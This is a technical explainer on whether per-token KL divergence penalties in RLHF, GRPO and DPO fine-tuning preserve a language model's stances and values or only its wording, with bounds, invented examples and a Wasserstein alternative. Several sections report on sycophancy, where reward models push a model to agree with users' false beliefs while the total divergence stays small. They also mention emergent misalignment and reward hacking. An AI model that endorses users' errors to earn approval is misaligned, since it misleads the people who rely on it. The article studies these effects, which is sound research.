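# Do Per-Token Divergence Penalties Preserve a Language Model's Meaning or Only Its Wording?

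## Penalties that keep a fine-tuned model near its reference

Fine-tuning means training a language model further after it has learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to teach a model a skill, or to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Fine-tuning can also damage things the model already did well, so many developers add a penalty that grows as the model's predictions move away from those of a frozen earlier copy, called the reference model. The most common penalty compares the probabilities the two models assign to each token, which is a word or part of a word. The evidence is mixed on whether this penalty also preserves a model's opinions, aims and values.

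Suppose a user asks whether closing a town's main street to cars would be good for local shops, and the reference model answers, "Closing the street would help local shops." After fine-tuning, the model might answer "Shopkeepers nearby would gain if cars could no longer drive there", which makes the same claim in other words, or "Closing the street would hurt local shops", which changes one word to make the opposite claim. Someone who relies on the advice would want a per-token penalty to be larger for the reversal than for the rewording. But the penalty depends only on the probabilities the two models assign to each token, and the rewording departs from the original answer at many tokens while the reversal departs at one.

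### Tokens, training stages and the reference model

Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software samples a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats this until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

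In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce example responses. Preference tuning uses comparisons in which people or another model pick the better of two responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use those choices to train a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then adjust the policy so that its responses score higher. PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are two algorithms for this adjustment. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. For mathematics and coding, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model.

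The reference model is usually the model that the current stage of training starts from. In *Regularization*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert says it is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint.

### KL divergence

The penalty's usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q it is

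$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

At a position where only the tokens "big" and "large" are possible, a reference model might give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence of the policy from the reference is then 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 nats. This is reverse KL, the usual penalty in reinforcement learning, and it is large where the policy gives high probability to something the reference model makes unlikely. Forward KL, which puts the reference first, is about 0.23 nats here and is large where the policy gives low probability to something the reference model makes likely. If the two tokens were "help" and "hurt", with the same probabilities, the reverse KL would still be about 0.31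 nats, because the formula uses only the probabilities.

For a whole response the comparison splits into one term per token:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here π is the policy, x the prompt, y the response, y_t its token at position t, and y_{<t} the tokens before it. The reverse KL divergence for the prompt is the average of this sum over responses the policy generates. A divergence budget is a cap that developers place on the sum over a response or a conversation.

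Training software estimates the average because there are far too many possible responses to compute it exactly. In Lambert's code, the policy generates a response, both models compute log-probabilities for its tokens, and the program subtracts one set from the other.

The plain log-ratio is called K1. A common alternative, K3, is r − 1 − log r, where r is the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. In the two-token example, K1 is 1.39 when the policy produces "large" and −0.41 when it produces "big", while K3 is 0.64 and 0.09 for the same tokens. Both average 0.31 when weighted by how often the policy produces each token. K3 is never negative and varies less from sample to sample in this example, which explains much of its appeal.

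### Where the penalty enters training

The standard objective is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β (λ in some works) is the penalty weight. Methods differ in where they put the KL term and in whose text they use to compute it.

RLHF with PPO subtracts β times the divergence estimate from the reward (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, *A Comedy of Estimators*, 2025). GRPO instead adds K3 to the training loss as a separate term. Both methods compute the penalty on the policy's own responses, though these often come from a slightly older copy of the policy because developers generate responses in large batches and then update the model several times. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model, corrects for this by multiplying each token's estimate by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older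 copy.

DPO derives from the same objective, although its loss has no explicit KL term. The policy that maximises reward minus β times KL multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales. A response that scores one point higher than another thus gains a factor of about 2.7 in relative probability when β is 1, and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Solving that formula for the reward gives β times the log-ratio between policy and reference, plus a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore trains the policy to raise the log-ratio of the preferred response above that of the rejected one, using a fixed set of preference pairs that the current policy need not have written. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so both responses can become less probable together. Lambert describes an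 additional loss term that some developers use to keep the preferred text probable in absolute terms.

The ordinary SFT loss does not include a reference model. Lambert shows that minimising this loss also minimises a forward KL divergence, but that divergence is from the training examples to the policy. A developer who wants to keep the policy near the original model has to add a second loss, λ times the KL divergence between the two models, and choose the text to compute it on, such as the training examples or a separate collection of ordinary prompts.

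The choice of text limits every form of the penalty. Training computes the divergence only on particular prompts, so it does not directly penalise changes in the policy's behaviour on other prompts.

### Why placement changes the effect

Training adjusts a model's parameters using gradients, which measure how small changes in the parameters would change the objective. A change to the policy affects its KL divergence from the reference by changing the log-ratio of each response and by changing which responses the policy tends to generate. A KL estimate in the reward does not capture the same effects as one in the loss, so two estimators with the same average can produce different updates.

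In the two-token example, if the policy's probability for "large" rises slightly from 0.4, the true reverse KL rises at a rate of 1.79. K1 in the reward gives this rate on average. K1 in the loss gives zero on average because the two tokens' contributions cancel. K3 in the loss gives 1.25, the slope of the forward KL.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, warned that differentiating a KL estimate as a loss usually gives the wrong gradient, so training does not enforce the intended penalty. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, tested the zero-gradient case, K1 in the loss, on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with a penalty weight of 0.5. The results were nearly indistinguishable from training with no penalty. They also proved that half the squared log-ratio, K2, works correctly as a loss if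 the current policy generated the text. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) states the same result.

GRPO's version of the penalty is too weak against large changes concentrated in a few tokens. Suppose fine-tuning raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.9. When the policy samples that token, the correct gradient has a coefficient of log 900, about 6.8. With K3 in the loss, the coefficient is just under 1, and it can't exceed 1 however much the probability rises. Liu and colleagues point out that this weakens the restraint late in training.

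Shah and colleagues compared the placements by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, using penalty weights from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every weight, and K1 in the loss made several runs unstable. Training was stable with the usual PPO placement, K1 in the reward, and the usual GRPO placement, K3 in the loss. For the Qwen model at the lowest weight, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. These accuracy scores don't measure what happened to the models' opinions, but the results show that the same β can restrain models by different amounts in different experiments.

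### Why developers use the penalty, and when they omit it

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy that optimises against it for long enough finds bad responses that score well. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. Shah and colleagues say the penalty should reduce three problems: language drift, over-optimisation of the reward, and catastrophic forgetting (the loss of abilities from earlier training). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the formula to make the same point about forgetting, because setting the penalty's weight to zero removes the original model from the objective.

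Good evidence supports the link with forgetting. Lambert reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal could predict how much a model had lost on earlier tasks from its KL divergence on the new task alone, with an R² of 0.96. None of these reasons is about preserving opinions. The closest is Lambert's remark that developers would like to stay close to the starting model's style, which is mostly a matter of wording.

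Developers have set the KL penalty's weight, β, in different ways. In a 2026 lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert recalls that the first work to apply RLHF to language models picked a target divergence and let a controller change β by up to 2% per update to reach it. Later recipes mostly fixed β at a small value, and several recent ones omit the penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, drops it from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks to speed up improvement. According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. In *Tmax* (2026), Ivison, Yin and colleagues set β to zero when they trained command-line agents; Lambert, a co-author, says that a small penalty had made training collapses less severe but had also lowered the reward. *SmartThinker*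 (2026) notes that setting β to zero also saves the computation of running the reference model.

Most of these recipes reward answers that a program can check, and such checkers are harder for a policy to exploit than reward models. The penalty sometimes still helps. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), when a model was trained to write database queries without a penalty, its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over tokens, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and its accuracy then stalled. With a penalty weight of 0.005 for the first 40 steps and 0.001 for the next 40, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept improving. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training collapsed easily without the penalty and recovered with a weight of only 0.0001. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, with little or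 none for mathematics.

Dropping the penalty does not always remove the pull towards earlier versions of the model. GLM-5's last training stage rewards the model, token by token, for matching checkpoints from its own earlier stages, to recover skills that later training had eroded. Other recipes, including Tmax, ignore tokens whose probability has moved too far from the copy of the model that generated the text. This limits each update but not the total distance from the starting model. For RLHF itself, Lambert's chapter describes the KL penalty as standard in most implementations as of 2026.

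### Wording, stance, intent and values

The meaning of a response is what it asserts, recommends or does, whatever words it uses. Wording is the choice among responses with the same meaning. Researchers can study both from outputs alone, by counting shared words or by asking people or another model whether two responses make the same claim.

A stance is the position a response takes on a question, and researchers usually class it as support, neutral or oppose. "Would help local shops" and "would hurt local shops" are opposite stances, but switching between them can add few nats of divergence when only one token has to change. Because sampled responses vary, researchers need many responses to the same question, preferably phrased in several ways, to judge a model's stance.

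Intent is the aim that a response serves, and no single output reveals it. One model might output "Closing the street would help shops" because the evidence in the prompt supports it. Another might output the same sentence because the user mentioned owning a bicycle shop. An experimenter can tell the two apart only by changing the user's description, keeping the evidence fixed and checking whether the answer changes.

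Values are priorities that hold across many questions, such as how much weight a model gives to honesty when a pleasing falsehood is available. They overlap with persona, the stable set of traits a model shows across unrelated conversations. Researchers infer both from behaviour over a wide range of prompts. They can also examine internal representations, the patterns of numbers inside the network as it processes text, by comparing them between the fine-tuned model and its reference or by training a classifier to detect a trait in them. However, a trait the classifier detects may not influence what the model does.

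A KL penalty compares the models' output probabilities on chosen text, so it acts on wording directly and on stance only through the words that express it. The choice of prompts matters even more for values. In emergent misalignment, a model shows broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples, and low divergence on those examples would not rule out harmful behaviour on other prompts.

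## What a small divergence guarantees about meaning

A KL penalty depends only on token probabilities, but a small enough divergence still limits how much a model's stances can change. That limit depends on the length of the response and on how often the reference model already took the opposite stance.

### From tokens to whole responses

Reverse KL is the average, over the policy's responses, of a sum of per-token log-ratios. To compute it, take one position at a time and hold the earlier tokens fixed. The policy samples the next token from its own probabilities, so the average log-ratio at that position is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. Averaging over the earlier text that the policy might have written, and adding up the positions, gives the chain rule:

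$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

T is the maximum response length, and 𝔼 is the average over text the policy writes. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for a method that leaves a model's parameters unchanged and adds vectors to its internal state as it generates text.

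The rule holds only if the earlier text comes from the policy. Adding up per-token divergences on a fixed set of examples gives a different quantity. If every example argues that closing the street would help shops, the sum doesn't measure what the policy writes after the word "hurt".

A cap on the divergence at each token also caps the total, but the cap on the total grows with length. A cap of 0.01 nats per token allows 2 nats over 200 tokens and 20 nats over 2,000. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses this reasoning for text that mixes two models. Each token comes from the first model unless the two models' next-token distributions differ by more than a threshold, in which case it comes from the second. The mixture's total divergence from the second model is then at most the threshold times the expected number of tokens from the first.

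Training software does not always fully penalise a response's total divergence. According to *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, a popular implementation defines a separate KL loss at each token and follows the sum of their gradients. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the gradient of the whole-response divergence weights each token by its own log-ratio plus those of all later tokens, whereas the token-level gradient uses only the token's own. Suppose the word "hurt" leads the policy into a paragraph that the reference model would be unlikely to write. The token-level version discourages the unlikely words in that paragraph but does not discourage "hurt" for leading to them.

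### Dividing the total between meaning and wording

Suppose a rule gives every response exactly one meaning m, such as support, neutral or oppose. The probability of a response is the probability of its meaning times the probability of that particular wording given the meaning. This is true of both models, so the log-ratio splits into two parts, and averaging over the policy's responses gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(m)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m)\big)}_{\text{meaning}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid m)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m)\big)}_{\text{wording given meaning}}$$

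with the prompt x left out for brevity. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, apply this identity to agents, whose outputs a program turns into actions. A JSON object and a function call that run the same database query are two wordings of one action. The derivation does not depend on what the labels stand for, so it works equally well for stances.

A person or a classifier has to supply the labels, because the probabilities don't indicate which responses mean the same thing. A finer set of labels moves some of the divergence from the wording term to the meaning term and leaves the total unchanged. If the only labels are "help" and "hurt", for example, adding a false statistic to a response counts as a change of wording.

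Neither term can be negative, so the divergence in meaning is never larger than the total. If a policy diverges from its reference by 0.1 nats over a whole response, its stances diverge by at most 0.1 nats, no matter how the labels group the responses. A large KL divergence is not by itself evidence of changed opinions, because a policy could be 50 nats from its reference and still take every stance exactly as often as the reference does.

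### How far a stance can move

Let q be the share of responses in which the reference model takes a given stance, and p the policy's share. With only two labels, for taking the stance and for not taking it, the meaning term becomes

$$\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Given q and the total divergence, a computer can find the largest p that satisfies the inequality. A simpler limit, which does not require q, is Pinsker's inequality:

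$$|p-q|\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Pinsker's inequality gives no information once the total divergence D reaches 2 nats, because its bound is then at least 1 and no probability can change by more than that. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), a statistics paper, recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality in that range. That inequality's bound, the square root of 1 − exp(−D), is always below 1. It is tighter than Pinsker's above 1.594 nats, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018). Solving for p directly is never worse than using Pinsker's inequality, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out, and is much better when the starting probability is small.

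The table applies all three to a stance that the reference model takes in 5% of its responses.

| Total divergence (nats) | Average per token over 200 tokens | Largest possible share, solved directly | Limit from Pinsker | Limit from Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | 9.9% | 15% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 24% | 37% | 48% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 56% | 76% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 82% | none | 98% |
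| 2.65 | 0.013 | 95% | none | none |

A total divergence of 0.02 nats over the whole response guarantees that a rare stance stays rare, but a total of 1 nat allows that stance to become the majority view. In a 200-token response, 1 nat averages only 0.005 nats per token.

Reverse KL also does little to stop a policy from losing a minority stance. If the reference model disagrees with users in 10% of its responses and the policy never does, the meaning term is log(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats. Moving from 10% disagreement to 100% would take log(1/0.1), or about 2.3 nats, which is about 20 times as much.

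### A reversed opinion and a change of tone

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the penalty can rank two changes. A user asks about closing the main street to cars, and answers run to 200 tokens. The reference model's answer is that the closure would hurt shops 5% of the time, and after fine-tuning this share is 95%. The smallest divergence that allows this is

$$0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}+0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.95}=0.9\log 19\approx 2.65\text{ nats}$$

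or 0.013 nats per token. The policy attains this minimum if it keeps the reference model's wording within each stance. If a single token decides between "help" and "hurt", the divergence is 2.65 nats at that token and zero at the other 199.

A different round of fine-tuning changes none of the model's stances but makes its answers chattier, with an average divergence of 0.05 nats per token, or 10 nats over 200 tokens. With the same penalty weight, the change of tone incurs nearly four times the penalty of the reversed opinion.

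Other numbers would give the opposite ranking. Raising a tone from one in ten of the reference model's responses to all of them takes only 2.3 nats, whatever the length of the responses. Raising a stance from one in a million responses to 95% takes at least 12.9 nats. The divergence required depends on how probable the new behaviour was under the reference model. The penalty is therefore a much stronger barrier to reversing a stance that the reference model took almost without exception than to reversing one on which its answers varied.

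A similar imbalance appears when a model writes long reasoning before a short answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without an answer key, where the model is rewarded when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. The model can earn this reward by giving the same answer every time, which the paper calls a "low-cost shortcut". Collapsing the reasoning as well would change a constant fraction of the tokens, and the paper proves that the KL divergence would then grow at least in proportion to length. The paper proposes removing both the reward signal and the KL penalty from the answer tokens, so that the model can learn only through its reasoning.

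### The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty

The limits so far concern what a policy could do with a given divergence. What it will do depends on the reward. The objective for a prompt is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r(y) is the reward for response y. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximising it amounts to matching the reference reweighted by reward, the distribution from which DPO derives:

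$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward, as in DPO, gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting that into the objective cancels the reference model from the logarithms and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when the policy equals π\*. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves it with a Lagrange multiplier and adds the condition that the reference model must give nonzero probability to every response the policy might use. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula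 to agents that act over many steps, using whole sequences of states in place of single responses and the total reward over each sequence as r.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

If two responses earn the same reward, their relative probabilities stay exactly as they were in the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering β does not change this.

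If the reward depends only on meaning, all wordings of a given meaning earn the same reward, so the best policy keeps the reference model's proportions among them. The wording term of the divergence is then zero, and all of the divergence comes from changes in meaning. Mu and colleagues state the equivalent result for agents. When the reward depends only on the action, training over complete outputs is exactly equivalent to choosing among actions with a KL penalty on the actions alone. A developer who hoped to anchor a model's opinions and let its phrasing vary would get the opposite, because the proportions of phrasings within each stance stay fixed while the balance of stances shifts as far as the reward justifies.

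In a second invented example, the reference model agrees with the user in 40% of its responses. Agreement gets a reward of 1, disagreement gets 0, and β is 0.1. Maximizing the objective multiplies the odds of agreement, initially 0.4/0.6, by exp(10), or about 22,000, which raises the agreement rate above 99.9%. The divergence over the whole response is about 0.92 nats, so the penalty is about 0.09, while the expected reward rises by 0.6.

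A larger penalty weight β limits the shift. At β = 1, agreement rises to 64%, and keeping it at or below 50% would require a β of about 2.5. These values depend on the scale of the reward, since multiplying both the reward and β by ten gives the same policy.

### When the reward also depends on wording

Real reward models respond to phrasing as well as content, and when β is small, even slight preferences matter. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low penalty weight. At that weight, a reward difference of 0.01 between two phrasings of the same claim multiplies the odds of the higher-reward phrasing over the other by about 22,000. The wording term is then no longer zero, and the policy may use one phrasing almost exclusively.

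A reward for wording can also change stances. The formula for π\* multiplies each meaning's share by a factor proportional to the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's wordings of it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this to study sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. Agreement becomes more common exactly when this average is higher for agreement than for correction. Because the exponential grows quickly, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can be enough, even when correction has the higher average reward.

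Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reward is 1 for a warm tone and 0 otherwise, regardless of content. The reference model agrees with the user 40% of the time, and its tone is warm in 60% of the responses that agree and 20% of those that disagree. With β = 0.1, the best policy is almost always warm, and agreement rises from 40% to 67%. The total divergence is about 1.02 nats, of which 0.88 comes from changes in wording and 0.14 from changes in meaning. A developer could miss the rise in agreement, because the total divergence makes the policy look close to its reference and the reward doesn't measure agreement.

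Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models score agreeing with a user's error above correcting it. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then drew several responses from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more responses, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others. A PPO-trained version of the model was also more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned version. Sycophancy changed in the direction of the average reward in these tests, but this is not guaranteed. Shapira and colleagues show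 that weakening the penalty, which gives more influence to the highest-scoring responses, can turn a fall in agreement into a rise.

When the reward is weak relative to β, the reference model's confidence should protect against changes in meaning. The change in agreement is then proportional to the reference model's probability of agreeing times its probability of disagreeing, so it almost vanishes when the reference model is confident. This protection can fail when the reward is stronger. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, a model trained from a reference model that agrees only 1% of the time would end up agreeing 99.6% of the time.

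Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that acts directly on meaning. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every response that endorses the user's false belief, just enough to bring agreement back to the reference model's level. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the optimum without the correction, among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference. In the warm-tone example, the deduction would be 0.11 if the user's belief is false. The method needs a classifier that reliably recognises agreement during training, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit the classifier's errors. They did not train a model with the correction.

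### What the guarantee does not cover

Training penalises the average divergence over the training prompts only, so the limit on stances does not extend to any other prompt, even one that differs only in format. Mu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on simple web tasks with the base model as reference, then reversed the order of the fields in its input. The correct decisions stayed the same, but the model's success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. This result concerns task skill, not opinions, but it shows that good behaviour under one format need not carry over to another. The same may be true of low divergence, since it is also a property of the model's behaviour.

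Averaging can also hide a large change on a few training prompts. If the policy matches the reference on 999 of 1,000 prompts and reverses a stance on the last, with a divergence of 2.65 nats, the average is below 0.003 nats per response. Similarly, a response can have a low average divergence per token even if the divergence is large at a few tokens.

A small divergence guarantees only that two models' outputs are similar. Two networks can assign identical probabilities to every response but compute them in different ways. Outputs also don't uniquely determine a model's aim. Mu and colleagues prove that different combinations of reference model and reward can produce exactly the same optimal policy. A model that recommends closing the street because of the evidence and one that recommends it to please the user may have zero divergence between them on every prompt in the training set.

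The penalty weight determines how strongly divergence is penalised, but it does not cap the total divergence. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that KL regularisation merely opposes the pressure from the reward, so preventing collapse depends on careful tuning. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any change to which the reference model gives some probability. A divergence budget does set a cap, but it has to be very low to protect a stance on which the reference model's answers were divided. In the agreement example, any budget above 0.92 nats would let the policy agree every time.

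Finally, a trained network may not reach the reweighted reference, which is the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* tested this with bigram models, which predict each token from the previous one alone, so that the objective's best solutions could be computed and compared. Across eight random starting models, training with the KL objective brought the share of valid outputs close to 100%, but diversity collapsed and the policy ended far from the ideal distribution. The bigram model closest to the ideal in forward KL still had a mean divergence of 0.95 nats from it, and only 43% of its outputs were valid. When a model cannot represent the ideal distribution, training may therefore change the proportions among equally rewarded responses. Training with K3 in the loss is not guaranteed to reach the ideal policy either.

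## A penalty based on similarity between words

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty, which ignores what tokens mean, with one based on the similarity between tokens. Its motivating example uses a vocabulary of four words: "cat", "kitten", "dog" and "table". Asked what is in a picture of a small cat, the reference model answers "cat", one policy answers "kitten" and another answers "table". The first policy is nearly right and the second is wrong, but KL is infinite for both because each favours a word that the reference model never uses. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL that stays finite, also gives both the same score.

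### The cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability between tokens. Moving some probability costs the amount moved times the distance between the two tokens:

$$W(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

Here C_ij is the distance between tokens i and j, and P is a plan that pairs the policy's probability on each token i with the reference model's probability on each token j. Each row of P must sum to the policy's probability on that row's token, and each column to the reference model's probability on that column's token. Na and colleagues set C_ij to the straight-line distance between the two tokens' embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens in the reference model before it processes any context.

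Suppose the reference model gives "cat" a probability of 0.85 and the other three words 0.05 each. One policy swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "kitten", and another swaps those of "cat" and "table". Both policies have a KL divergence of 0.8 × log 17, or about 2.27 nats, from the reference model. If the distance from "cat" is 1 for "kitten" and 4 for "table", the Wasserstein distances are 0.8 and 3.2, because each policy moves a probability of 0.8.

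Finding the best plan exactly is too slow to do at every position of every response. Na and colleagues therefore subtract a small multiple ε of the plan's entropy from the cost, which favours plans that spread probability over many pairs. The best plan then has the form

$$P_{ij}=u_i\,\exp(-C_{ij}/\varepsilon)\,v_j$$

and the Sinkhorn algorithm finds the multipliers u and v. It starts with all of them at 1, adjusts u until the rows match the policy, adjusts v until the columns match the reference model, and repeats. Na and colleagues ran 10 rounds for a summarisation task and 50 for dialogue, with ε at 0.01.

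The penalty for token i, φ_i = ε log u_i, is the rate at which the distance would rise if the policy gave that token slightly more probability. (The paper prints the formula with a minus sign, which contradicts its own derivation.) In the four-word example, φ is about 1 higher for "kitten" than for "cat", and about 4 higher for "table", while the KL log-ratio is 2.83 for both. Training subtracts β times φ from the reward at each token the policy samples, where PPO normally subtracts the log-ratio, so the rest of the algorithm can stay the same.

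Two shortcuts keep the computation manageable. The software stores distances only from each token to its 512 nearest neighbours and treats all others as infinitely far away. At each position, it also keeps only the 128 most likely tokens from each model, plus the sampled one, and groups the rest together. With these shortcuts, the method added 2.5% to the training time per step.

### How the new penalty treats a reversed stance

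The Wasserstein penalty accounts for a synonym only when it appears at the same position as the original word. "Shopkeepers nearby would gain" and "Closing the street would help" express the same claim, but their first words, "Shopkeepers" and "Closing", are not especially similar. A paraphrase that reorders a sentence can therefore still receive a large penalty.

The new penalty also protects the reference model's confident stances less than KL does. In the earlier example, where one token decides between "help" and "hurt", raising the probability of "hurt" to 95% gives a KL divergence of 2.65 nats if it started at 5% and 12.9 nats if it started at one in a million. The Wasserstein penalties are almost equal, at 0.90 and 0.95 times the distance between the two words, because they depend on how much probability moves and hardly at all on how unlikely "hurt" was at the start.

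If responses with "hurt" earn more reward than those with "help", each unit of probability moved from "help" to "hurt" gains the reward difference but incurs a penalty of β times the distance between the words. The best policy therefore moves no probability until the reward difference exceeds this penalty, and then moves all of it. With the β of 0.05 that Na and colleagues chose for summarisation, the threshold is 0.2 if the words are 4 apart and 0.05 if they are 1 apart, so whether the penalty protects a stance depends heavily on how far apart the embeddings place opposite words. The stance is safer below the threshold than under KL, which always lets the reward shift the odds a little, but once the threshold is passed, the reference model's confidence has no effect. The entropy term makes the threshold less sharp, and the shortcut that treats distant tokens as infinitely far apart would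 block many changes that the plain formula allows.

### Does the penalty follow similarity of meaning?

Na and colleagues tested this directly. They trained Gemma-2B, an open-weight Google model with 2 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to hold helpful and harmless conversations (Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset). They then checked whether a larger average penalty went with a lower similarity between the trained policies' responses and the reference model's. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which uses context-dependent vectors to match each token in one text with the most similar token in the other. *BERTScore* (2019), which introduced the metric, shows that it recognises synonyms and changes of word order. For example, it scores "will reduce" as close to "to cut", while an older metric based on shared words does not.

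Na and colleagues reversed the sign of each penalty before correlating it with BERTScore, because a larger penalty should mean less similarity. For KL, the correlation was 0.17 on summaries and 0.02 on dialogue. For the new Wasserstein penalty, it was 0.22 and 0.17. The Wasserstein penalty correlated more strongly with similarity on both tasks, but even its highest correlation accounts for less than 5% of the variation in similarity. Random sampling may be part of the reason, since two responses from the same model can also differ a good deal. Na and colleagues do not report how many responses they compared, so it is hard to judge whether the small gap on summaries is more than noise.

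On summaries, the two penalties were also strongly correlated during training, with a coefficient of 0.917, so a straight-line fit explains about 84% of the variation in either one. Na and colleagues scaled both penalties by their chosen weights, put them on a common range, and found that the fitted line had a slope of 0.579. They conclude that the Wasserstein penalty tends to be more lenient.

BERTScore is poor at detecting reversed claims. *BERTScore* acknowledges that the metric has difficulty with factual errors. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of how translation metrics handle sentiment, found that BERTScore averaged 0.85 for translations with one critical error, such as a word replaced by its opposite. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes two earlier studies in which most metrics of this kind gave negated sentences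 relatively high scores. A penalty could therefore correlate well with BERTScore and still fail to distinguish "would help" from "would hurt".

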